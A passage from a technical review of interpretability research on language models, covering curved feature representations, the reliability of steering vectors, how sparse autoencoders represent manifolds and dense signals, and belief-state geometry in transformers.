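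The method also worked on a structure that Llama could only have learned from the prompt. The researchers assigned unrelated words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words across it. Llama's activations formed a curved sheet that preserved the grid's layout. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed only the predicted word's column, and moving along the other changed only its row.

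### The circle returns after the sum

The two studies are consistent if we follow the calculation through the layers. The starting month is represented on a circle at its own token. Engels and colleagues intervened at the equivalent token in the weekday task, where they changed the starting day by moving it round the weekday circle. By layer 15, Llama has copied the number of months to the last token. It seems to copy the starting month there at about layer 18, where the neurons add the two as ordinary numbers. A circle for the answer appears in layers 22 to 25. By layer 28, the addition is finished, and moving the representation round the answer circle overwrites the result.

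The late circle can therefore shape the output without taking part in the addition. It may help to represent uncertainty. When Wurgaft and colleagues asked the larger Llama 3.1 70B to add as many as 20 days, its answers were less certain for longer intervals. Its activations formed a stack of circles, like rings round a cylinder. Moving round a ring changed the day in order, and the outputs were more spread out on the rings for longer intervals.

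Neither study explains how 14 becomes February. The conversion happens somewhere between layer 18 and the output. Feucht and colleagues leave this step for future work, and Wurgaft and colleagues say they have not tried manipulating intermediate variables. So the evidence rules out the circle of months as the place where the model does the addition, but the circle could still help reduce the sum to a month.

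### The mountain car

The simulated car that Goodfire used to introduce steering along curves comes from the same study by Wurgaft and colleagues. An encoder turns each image into 64 numbers, and a recurrent network uses these and the chosen action to predict the next frame. The curve of car positions bends so far that its ends nearly meet, and the activations for the car at the left wall are close to those for the car near the goal on the right. A straight path through activation space can therefore take a shortcut between distant positions.

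In this case, distance along the activation curve had a correlation above 0.99 with distance along the "behaviour" curve, while straight-line distance had a correlation of only 0.06. But the researchers calculated "behaviour" from the activations, not from the predicted frames. They gave each car position a probability based on the distance between the current activation and the average activation for that position, so the two curves were bound to agree closely. The predicted frames described earlier are better evidence, because they stayed coherent only when the activation followed the curve.

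A linear probe could still read the car's position from these activations with an R² of about 0.95. But a good probe doesn't guarantee that straight-line steering will work, because the steering has to pass through activations that the rest of the network can handle.

### Does curvature make steering vectors unreliable?

Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that steering vectors often have erratic effects because they move activations in a straight line through a space that is curved. This explanation would matter most for traits such as sycophancy and refusal, which people want to steer, but there is much less evidence for it there.

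*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis by Joschka Braun, measured how reliably steering works in Llama 2 7B Chat. It used 36 sets of two-choice questions, each set about one trait, such as a preference for immediate rewards. For each trait, Braun built a steering vector from pairs of answers, one showing the trait and one not, and added it at layer 13. Steering worked on average, but for about a third of the questions it made the desired answer less likely relative to the alternative. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across traits.

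Traits were easier to steer when the activation differences for individual pairs pointed more closely in the same direction as the steering vector, and when the two groups of activations were better separated along that direction. Changing the training prompts made little difference to overall success. Seven types of prompt produced vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but these vectors tended to succeed and fail on the same traits.

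Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight direction poorly approximates a non-linear representation, but the thesis did not fit a curve to any of the traits. The results could also arise if a dataset mixed several distinct behaviours, or if the trait's direction were straight but hard to estimate amid other variation. Linear classifiers still separated the two groups almost completely for the traits that were hardest to steer. This doesn't establish which explanation is right, because the classifiers were tested on the data used to fit them, and with 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can usually separate any 1,000 points.

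Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the analysis to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance of the positive group + total variance of the negative group)

where μ is the steering vector. Its correlation with how strongly steering changed the answers was 0.76. They also tried artificial data in which the true feature was a straight direction by construction. There, the ratio closely tracked how well the steering vector had recovered that direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Noise can therefore spoil a steering vector even when the feature is perfectly linear.

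The intrinsic dimension of the activation differences was a weak predictor, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.39 in individual models. This does not rule out geometry as an explanation, because a tightly bent curve has the same intrinsic dimension as a straight line. Bhattarai and Alhanai also point out that their results are correlations. A direct test would fit a curve for a trait that is hard to steer, then check whether steering along the curve makes fewer answers move the wrong way.

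### Tests for a shape that is part of the mechanism

These experiments suggest a set of tests that a shape should pass before researchers treat it as part of how a model performs a task:

- The shape should be present at the layer and token where the model does the step in question. The circle of months fails this test for addition, despite being easy to find at another token and in later layers.
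- Inserting points calculated from the shape should change the output as predicted, including for values left out when fitting it. Rival shapes should do worse when they have the same number of coordinates and replace the same part of the activation.
- The intervention should work at the strength that activations normally have. The decimal circles pass only in part, because steering with them needed a factor of ten.
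- If the claim is about a path, the outputs along the whole path should match. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) reports that as the number of possible answers grows, a learned geometry can diverge from the model's own along the way and still arrive at the right endpoint.
- An activation that carries the wrong operation should fail to produce the right answer. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) uses this control when it transplants activations between separate circuits with similar circular structure. Its donor comes from the same source task but performs the wrong shift. The study concludes that mismatched operations limit how far circuits can use a shared structure.
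- Researchers should find weights that make use of the shape, and removing those weights should cause the errors that the shape predicts. The odd–even neurons in Llama come close to this standard. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attention heads that align the character count with the line width meet the first half of it.

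## What do sparse autoencoders recover when a feature is curved?

Researchers have to find a shape before they can test it in these ways. An SAE lets them search without a list of concepts, but it can only represent an activation as a sum of directions. It therefore has to break a circle into directions, which it can do in several ways.

### Building a circle from directions

Suppose a feature's activations lie evenly around a circle of radius one, centred on the origin. Two perpendicular directions could describe every point if their coefficients could be negative, but an SAE's coefficients can't be, so two directions only reach the wedge between them. Covering the whole plane takes at least three directions. If they are 120° apart, every point lies in the wedge between two of them. For example, the point at 30° is 1.15 times the direction at 0° plus 0.58 times the direction at 120°.

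An SAE could instead place twelve directions around the circle, 30° apart, and use only the nearest one for each point. Each direction then detects one arc. The encoder can do this with a threshold of 0.966 (the cosine of 15°) on the inner product of the activation and each direction, so that each entry switches on only for points within 15° of its direction.

The table shows that using one direction per point leaves some reconstruction error, and using two removes it. But the sparsity penalty may still increase with the total size of the coefficients.

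| Directions | Average squared error, nearest one only | Average sum of coefficients, nearest two |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 1.65 |
| 6 | 8.7% | 1.10 |
| 12 | 2.3% | 1.02 |
| 24 | 0.6% | 1.01 |

So an SAE can lower its training loss by covering the circle with more and more local entries, which researchers call tiling. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on a circle and got this result with 4, 8 and 24 entries.

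Michaud and colleagues worry that tiling wastes capacity, because an entry used to tile a common curve is not available for a rarer feature. In one of their simulations, a single common curve took so many entries that an SAE with 100 million of them found only 3 million features. This happens when adding entries reduces the loss from the curve slowly enough, relative to how quickly features become rarer. Nobody knows either rate for a real model, so they leave open whether real SAEs have this problem.

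They also found that SAEs did not tile when the distance from the origin varied as well as the angle. The threshold is a likely reason. A vector twice as long passes the 0.966 threshold anywhere within 61° of the direction, so the entry is no longer active only on a narrow arc. If distance from the origin represents how strongly a feature is present, as it would in Olah's account of linear features, real circles probably vary in this way.

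### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In compact capture, a small fixed group of entries, no larger than the manifold's embedding dimension, acts as coordinates for the whole shape and reconstructs every point to within a set error. In shattering, each entry covers its own patch of the manifold, and hardly any two are active together. In dilution, several entries are active at each point and the active group changes gradually along the manifold, but no small group can reconstruct all of it.

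The twelve arc detectors shatter the circle. If four or five of them were active at every point, they would dilute it instead. The three-direction solution is close to capture but just misses the formal definition, which allows only two entries for a circle. All three arrangements can have a low reconstruction error, so you can't use the error to distinguish them.

### The subspace recovery theorem

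Bhalla and colleagues prove that compact capture is possible under certain conditions. The main one limits the dictionary's coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its directions. Suppose that a manifold lies in a k-dimensional flat subspace (apart from a constant offset), that some k of the dictionary's directions span exactly this subspace, and that

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

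If the SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most λ, those k directions alone reconstruct it with an error proportional to λ.

The proof compares an exact description of a point, which uses only the k directions, with the SAE's code for the same point, which may also use directions outside the group. Both decode to nearly the same activation, so their difference must decode to nearly zero. In a dictionary with low coherence, outside directions are too different from the k directions to cancel them. The coefficients on the outside directions must therefore be small, and dropping them barely changes the reconstruction.

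For k = 2, the condition requires every pair of directions to be within about 20° of perpendicular, and for k = 6, the dimension of the character-count subspace in Claude 3.5 Haiku, within about 5°. One pair of similar entries anywhere in the dictionary violates it. Even the three directions for the circle have a coherence of 0.5, above the k = 2 limit of one third.

The theorem also assumes what Bhalla and colleagues call an idealised sparse decoder in place of the SAE's trained encoder. This decoder takes the learned dictionary and computes the coefficients by orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts what the chosen directions explain, and repeats on the remainder. The decoder can use negative coefficients and revise earlier ones, whereas a trained encoder makes a single pass. The theorem assumes that k suitable directions exist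 but gives no reason to expect training to find them.

### Known shapes and real ones

To see what SAEs learn in training, Bhalla and colleagues made artificial activations from 48 known shapes, six versions each of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They placed each shape at a random orientation in 128 dimensions and summed points from four shapes to make each activation. They then trained SAEs with 512 dictionary entries, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once, and measured how well a few entries could rebuild each shape.

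Capture was best with about four active entries. When fewer were active, unrelated shapes shared entries, and when more were active, many of the entries active at each point were redundant. Even at its best, capture was incomplete, because four shapes together span ten or eleven dimensions on average, which four entries cannot fully describe. The benchmark is also easier than a language model, because its 48 shapes have a combined embedding dimension of about 126 and could have fitted into the space without overlapping.

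Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on real activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They chose concepts with known values, such as weekdays, years, ages, temperatures and colours, and reconstructed each concept's manifold from a growing number of dictionary entries. Reconstruction kept improving well past the manifold's embedding dimension before levelling off. Requiring non-negative coefficients can't explain this, because it adds only one direction to the number needed. The researchers conclude that SAEs trained on real activations dilute manifolds.

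Individual entries still respond to recognisable parts of a curve. On the curve of years, some entries respond to the last digit of the year, so they become active every ten years, while others respond to the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a temperature curve where the entry at one end is labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and the label at the other end is about extreme heat. Both labels are accurate, but neither refers to a temperature scale.

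### Regrouping entries that are active together

If one curve is spread over many entries, it may be possible to group those entries back together. Engels and colleagues grouped entries that point in similar directions, but entries for the same curve need not do so. In the twelve-direction circle, for example, entries a quarter-turn apart are perpendicular.

Bhalla and colleagues used the pattern of activity instead. They recorded only whether each entry was active (s = 1) or inactive (s = −1) and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

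p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often entry i is active overall, so an entry that is active on nearly every input gets a large h and weak couplings. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the direct link between entries i and j. It is zero if the two are independent given the activity of all the others, even if they are often active together because each is linked to a third entry.

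The signs of the couplings depend on how the SAE represents the manifold. Captured manifolds have positive couplings because their entries are active together, shattered manifolds have negative ones because entries for different patches are not, and diluted manifolds have a mixture. The researchers therefore ignored the sign, grouped entries with strong couplings, and checked whether each group's activity had only a few main dimensions. On the artificial shapes, this method recovered the correct groups most cleanly with about 8 to 16 active entries.

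In Llama, they compared five measures of similarity on nine entries, three each for colours, weekdays and temperatures. The Ising couplings separated the three manifolds well, but similarity of direction did not. A simpler measure, the chance that one entry is active given that another is, also worked well, so this small test doesn't show that the full Ising model is necessary. When they applied the method to a whole SAE, they found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

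Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping a workaround, because diluted entries that respond to several things blur the pattern. They would prefer tools that treat a whole geometric object as the basic unit. Block-sparse featurizers, which learn directions in small groups, are one attempt to do this.

### Twenty-three labels for one rhyme

Goodfire found a curve in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". The curve runs from perfect rhymes such as "door", through near-rhymes such as "car", to poor rhymes such as "wire". An SAE needed 23 entries to rebuild it. The entries' automatically generated labels include words beginning with "Port", the token "Horde" in games and fantasy, human evolutionary history, the sides of triangles, and the boundaries between XML tags.

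Seventeen of the 23 labels describe words that contain the letters "or", so someone who saw the full list might guess that it had to do with spelling or sound. But they could not tell from the list that the words form an ordered scale from good rhymes to bad ones, and a researcher would normally see these labels one at a time among tens of thousands of others. Neither the plot nor the labels show that the model uses the curve to write rhymes.

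### Different seeds, similar subspaces

An SAE can tile a circle equally well starting from any angle, so two SAEs trained on the same activations might learn different directions for it. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this could explain the well-known complaint that an SAE's features change with the random seed used to initialise it.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the seed, and measured how often the same entries reappeared. They counted an entry as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had an entry with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the latter group to about 8% of entries, where it levelled off.

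The unstable entries were active less often and mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing them did far less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable entries, even with four times as many unstable entries removed to allow for their lower frequency.

However, the unstable entries together occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main subspace they spanned in one SAE described the unstable entries in another almost as well. To see how this could arise, Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 artificial features, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 with almost every seed, but an entry for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. SAEs trained with different seeds could find the plane but represent it with different directions.

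This shows that an ambiguous choice of directions can make features unstable, but not that curves cause the instability in GPT-2. The unstable entries there had an effective dimension of 59–65% of the space, or about 450 to 500 dimensions, far more than any of the curves described so far. A finely tiled circle would also count as stable in this study, because if we rotate the twelve directions by 15°, each old direction still has a new one with a cosine similarity of 0.97. Bhalla and colleagues have more direct evidence. When they compared different types of SAE, individual directions matched poorly, but the entries' responses to points on a given manifold matched well.

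### The case for SAEs

If an SAE reconstructs every point on a curve accurately, its code must contain the information that describes the curve. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that dilution scatters this geometry but does not destroy it. The scattered pieces can be enough to start an analysis, as they were in Gurnee and colleagues' work on line breaking in Claude Haiku.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the original view that activations are sparse sums of fixed features. They argue that, if this is true, an SAE too small to learn every feature should learn the most common ones, and larger SAEs should keep these and add rarer ones. They tested this on two text-embedding models, with SAEs of up to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different texts shared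 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

They also found that small sets of SAE features could reproduce manifolds of dates and colours. They think a curve can arise from ordinary features that tend to be active together, as others have suggested for the months, even if the features' directions are unrelated.

Peng and colleagues provide good evidence that SAE features are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence against curved features. They count two directions as a match at a cosine similarity of 0.7. If a larger SAE tiled the circle with 24 directions instead of twelve, every old direction would have a new one within 7.5° and would count as preserved. Their proof that the fixed features are unique also assumes that every combination of a certain number of features occurs in some input. That assumption would normally fail for a circle, because patches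 on opposite sides would never occur together.

### Trained SAEs and random ones

A more basic objection is that SAEs would score well on the usual tests even if they had learned very little. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%.

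They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with versions in which part of the SAE stayed random. The most successful version kept each direction's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. It came close to ordinary SAEs on how well a language model could predict an entry's activity from its label (0.87 against 0.90), on finding a named concept with one entry (0.69 against 0.72) and on changing one fact without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

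Calling this version random is misleading, though, because its directions can still learn a lot from the data. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have one of 0.6 to a direction learned from the data, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. SAEs with completely fixed random directions explained 58% of the variance, against 85% for a trained SAE, and scored 0.57–0.62 on editing facts, against 0.72–0.74. But they matched trained SAEs at finding concepts in at least one setting, so doing well on that test is weak evidence that an SAE's directions are meaningful.

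Other comparisons show that training gives a clear advantage in reconstruction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs with principal components in nine language models, excluding the largest component and allowing 64 coefficients for the rest.

In this 2026 comparison, the 64 components that best fit each token left 59% of the remaining variance in Llama 3.1 8B unexplained, while an SAE left 25%.

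An SAE also has many more directions to choose from, which could account for part of the gap. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates the two effects, using models of satellite data rather than language. In one model, 16 directions chosen for each input from 1,024 fixed random ones explained 78% of the variance, compared with 70% for the first 16 principal components. In the other model, random directions did about as well as principal components, explaining about 53% of the variance, while a trained SAE explained 91.6%. Better reconstruction does not always mean more selective features. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) reports that, in a model of patients' medical histories, the SAE had the lowest error but random features beat it on some measures of selectivity.

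Gerasimov and colleagues separate learned structure from chance by checking whether entries reappear with a different seed. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many entries still received convincing labels, but few reappeared. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that an entry corresponds to something the model has learned, and reappearance is better evidence.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how people evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves, and the reconstruction results show that training does find structure in the data. The remaining dispute is over whether single dictionary entries are the units the model uses. For curved features, it would be useful to repeat Bhalla and colleagues' measurements with random dictionaries, to see whether a trained SAE needs fewer entries to rebuild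 the same curve.

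## What is carried by signals that are active almost all the time?

An SAE needs extra dictionary entries to represent curved features, whereas a feature that is always present takes up some of the SAE's few active entries on every token. SAE training should therefore discourage dense entries, but SAEs routinely contain some that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. For a long time it was unclear whether these entries reflected something in the model or were a by-product of SAE training.

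### Opposite pairs

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies SAE entries, also called latents, that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Many of these entries come in pairs that point in opposite directions. An SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so a variable that takes both positive and negative values along one line needs an entry for each sign.

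To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each entry i the score

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where e is the direction an entry reads from the activation and d is the direction it writes to the reconstruction. If both are opposite for two entries, each cosine is −1 and the score is 1. Most entries active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pairing means that the activity of one entry understates how dense the underlying variable is. A variable that is always present, and positive half the time, would appear as two entries that are each active on 50% of tokens.

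Sun and colleagues tested whether SAE training itself creates the dense entries. They identified the subspace spanned by the dense entries of an SAE for the model's last layer, set that part of every activation to zero, and trained a new SAE on the rest. Very few dense entries appeared. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary entries, the new SAE had many dense entries. If the training objective produced dense entries by itself, it should have produced them in both cases.

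This is good evidence that the activations contain something dense, but weaker evidence that each entry corresponds to a single dense variable. Many rare features could share a small subspace that is active almost all the time because at least one of them usually is, and removing the subspace would remove them all. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense entries are noisy mixtures of this kind.

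### What the dense entries track

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense entries with automatic tests, such as the correlation between an entry's direction and the distance from the last full stop. The main groups were:

| What the entries track | Where they are most common |
|---|---|
| Position in the sentence or paragraph | Before layer 10 |
| Position in the whole text | All layers |
| Whether the word carries meaning (a noun or verb, say, not "the") | Early layers |
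| The current topic | Middle layers |
| The first letter of the next token | Last layer |
| How uncertain the next-token prediction is | Last layers |

Position is the easiest to explain, since a model always needs a rough estimate of its position in the sentence to predict the full stop.

The uncertainty signal affects predictions through rescaling. The model rescales the final activation to a standard size just before a matrix converts it into a score for each possible next token. The matrix gives almost no weight to certain directions, so a large component in one of them mainly shrinks everything else, which brings the scores closer together and makes the prediction less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed one such component, predictions became more certain, and this effect mostly disappeared when they held the rescaling fixed. Entries aligned with these low-weight directions made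 up 40% of the dense entries in the last layer, although some of them had no noticeable effect on certainty.

The topic entries are the most surprising because their meaning seems to change from text to text. One pair of entries in layer 12 separated facts about casinos from passages about finding a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one entry or the other as it continued various texts. They then asked a second model which passages each continuation resembled. For several pairs, steering reliably moved the continuation towards the expected topic. The second model was undecided in 2–5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts.

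These directions may work like a variable in a computer program, which keeps its name while its contents change. If so, no fixed label could describe one. Sun and colleagues can't rule out the less interesting explanation that each direction has one constant but very abstract meaning. They have explained fewer than half of the dense entries they found.

### Massive activations are large but rare

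A signal can dominate an SAE without being dense. Many language models produce very large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first. Attention heads tend to attend to these tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that these values cause 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models to lie along the first principal component. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first token of each text reduces that share from 97% to 3%.

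This distorts the usual measure of an SAE's quality. If the first component holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share outside the component ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w)

For Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

It also distorts judgements about which entries matter. Suppose the first of two coordinates is the massive direction, and two entries point along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Together they produce (1.2, 0), the same output as a single aligned entry with strength 1.2. Many SAEs limit only the number of active entries, so their objective does not favour the single entry as long as there is room for both. Different random seeds then lead to different combinations. Removing one entry from the pair leaves a false 0.8 in the second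 coordinate, which damages the model's predictions and makes the entry look important. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important entries did not reappear with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

Gerasimov and colleagues had found that stable entries matter more than unstable ones. The two results are compatible because the pattern reverses only among the top-ranked entries. Across the whole dictionary, important entries were slightly more likely to reappear.

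A penalty on the size of the coefficients removes most of the problem, since the penalty is 2 for the pair in the example and 1.2 for the single entry. In GPT-2, such a penalty raised the share of the top 50 that reappeared from 6% to 95%. Another solution is to subtract the first component before training and add it back afterwards. This also reduced the error outside the component by a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models. SAEs can describe massive activations with one extra coefficient, so these activations are a poor example of something SAEs can't describe.

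### The error that larger SAEs do not remove

SAEs also leave part of the activation unexplained, and this part might contain other dense signals. Gao and colleagues had found that larger SAEs have less error, but that the error seems to level off above zero. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) looked for patterns in this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The analysis skipped the first 200 tokens of each text, which should have excluded the massive activations at the start.

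They split the error, x − SAE(x), into a part that a linear map can predict from the activation x and a remainder. The linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. An SAE would leave linear error if it ignored a whole subspace, because the error would then contain the projection of x onto that subspace. This is true whether the points in the subspace form a line, a cloud or a circle, so linear error is not evidence that the missing features lie along straight lines.

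Larger SAEs had less linear error, presumably because they had learned more features. But with the number of active entries fixed, the nonlinear error in the middle layers stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew. Extrapolating these trends, Engels and colleagues expect even very large SAEs to have some linear error. That error would be a natural place to look for dense subspaces. Engels and colleagues also suggest giving SAEs a small side channel without a sparsity limit.

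The nonlinear error is harder to interpret. A new SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and had entries that were slightly harder to label. A more powerful method of choosing the coefficients left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Adding this error back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions about as much as expected for its size, so it isn't harmless noise.

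Nonlinear error doesn't have to come from curved features. An SAE's encoder contains thresholds, and an entry that switches on or off at the wrong point causes nonlinear error even if the true feature is a straight line. The better method of choosing coefficients makes these threshold errors less likely to be the whole explanation, but it still used the original dictionary. So the study shows that scaling up SAEs leaves something unexplained, but not whether it is dense, curved or a side effect of the SAE.

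### Keeping track of a hidden state

In small models, researchers can predict a dense signal in advance. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used a hidden Markov model, which is a random process whose state an observer can't see. This one had three states and three letters, A, B and C. At each step, the state stays the same with probability 90% or moves to each of the others with probability 5%. The process then emits the letter that matches its new state with probability 85%, or each of the other letters with probability 7.5%.

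To predict the next letter as well as possible, an observer needs a probability for each hidden state. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state, η. After letter x, it becomes

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

where each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of moving from one given state to another and emitting x.

An observer who knows nothing starts at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and after an A the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next letter is B, the update first allows for a change of state, so the probability of the first state becomes 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.7725, and each of the others becomes 0.11375. It then multiplies these by the probability that each state emits a B, which gives 0.058, 0.097 and 0.009. Dividing by their sum gives (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The order B, A would swap the first two numbers, so the belief depends on the order of the letters as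 well as their counts.

Every belief is a point in a triangle, like the next-token probabilities in the earlier fractal example, but here each corner represents certainty about the state. The general name for this shape is a simplex. The beliefs that different sequences produce form a fractal inside it.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter and never showed it the hidden states. They then fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, including on held-out data. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The signal is completely dense, since there is a belief at every token, but it needs only two dimensions and a linear map can recover it.

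For this process, the belief and the probabilities of the next letter contain the same information. They differ in a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between predictions, so the network had kept distinctions that would matter only for later predictions. However, the full geometry appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

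Shai and colleagues showed that the network represents beliefs, but because they did not intervene on it, they did not show that it updates them by Bayes' rule. They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves the second task without representing the beliefs linearly, so a linear representation isn't inevitable.

### Beliefs in language models

Large models can learn such processes from a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. These scores overstate the result, because probes also did surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before. In most cases, though, scores were higher for the full process.

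The interventions are more convincing. Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief at the last ten tokens with one from a different sequence. The model's prediction shifted to match the new belief, but not when they inserted a random belief. However, the next-letter probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so replacing the belief changed them too. It remains unclear whether the model uses the rest of the belief to predict later letters.

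Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) artificially added a known hidden state. A steered model wrote text while moving between eight hidden states arranged in a ring, and a second model was trained only on that text. A linear map could read the belief about the hidden state from the second model, with an R² about 0.08 higher than for a control model trained on the same eight states but not their order. Much of the score therefore comes from information about the current state, and only a little from information about how states follow one another.

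There is still little evidence for belief states in ordinary text. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for them by grouping SAE entries in Gemma 2 9B and fitting a simplex to each group. Entries can fill a triangle merely because each covers a small part of it, so Levinson tested whether a point's position in the simplex predicted the next token better than the best single entry. Five of 13 candidates passed, and none of the three random groups did. This comparison favours the simplex, since a position contains several numbers and an entry only one. Only one candidate, which seems to track first, second and third person, also did well when Levinson steered with it. Even for that candidate, position was the better predictor near the corners but not in the interior, where a true mixture should have the greatest advantage.

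### When a belief is also curved

A model's representation of its belief about a quantity can be both dense and curved. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions matched the distribution. As the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700, the model's activations moved along a curve. Varying the spread produced a second curve.

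When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the model's predicted mean followed quickly. The predicted spread widened at first and took about 300 tokens to return to normal, so the activations did not just move along the curve of means.

Sarfati and colleagues also steered the model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. Moving along the curve kept the spread close to 100, while moving in a straight line towards the activations for 700 made it much wider. Averaging the probabilities in the distributions for 300 and 700 would give a distribution with two humps, a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities would instead give exactly the right distribution. Whether a straight path works therefore depends on what the activations encode linearly, and the model's behaviour looks more like averaging the probabilities.

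These beliefs are dense only in a particular kind of prompt. The curve for the mean of a list of numbers is presumably irrelevant to a recipe, as is the weekday circle.

### Dense vectors in search engines

"Dense" has a different meaning in search engineering. A dense retrieval system turns each query and passage into a vector with hundreds of entries, nearly all non-zero, and looks for passages whose vectors are similar to the query's. Sparse retrieval represents a text by the words it contains.

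Like a residual-stream vector, a dense embedding can be sparse in another basis. Suppose there are four topics, with the directions

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½)

A text about the second topic alone has four non-zero coordinates. But the inner products of its vector with the four directions are 0, 1, 0 and 0, so a single number describes it.

Real embeddings seem to have some of this structure. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) trained an SAE on the vectors of a dense retrieval system and described its entries in ordinary language. Searching by matching the active concepts required fewer matching units than searching by words, and it worked on queries where word-based search struggles. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that an SAE with 8,192 entries, applied to the text-embedding model BGE-base, left a residual of 0.19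 with 32 active entries and 0.13 with 128, so a sparse code captures most of the vector but not all.

Even when individual SAE entries are readable, together they may not form a list of a text's contents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) found that, in SAE entries computed from a small Gemma model's internal activations, adding an adjective to a noun switched off some of the noun's entries. If the entries were independent parts, "yellow shovel" should keep all the entries for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". The overlap between two words' active entries also matched human categories slightly less well than the similarity of the original vectors did.

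### When no sparse description exists

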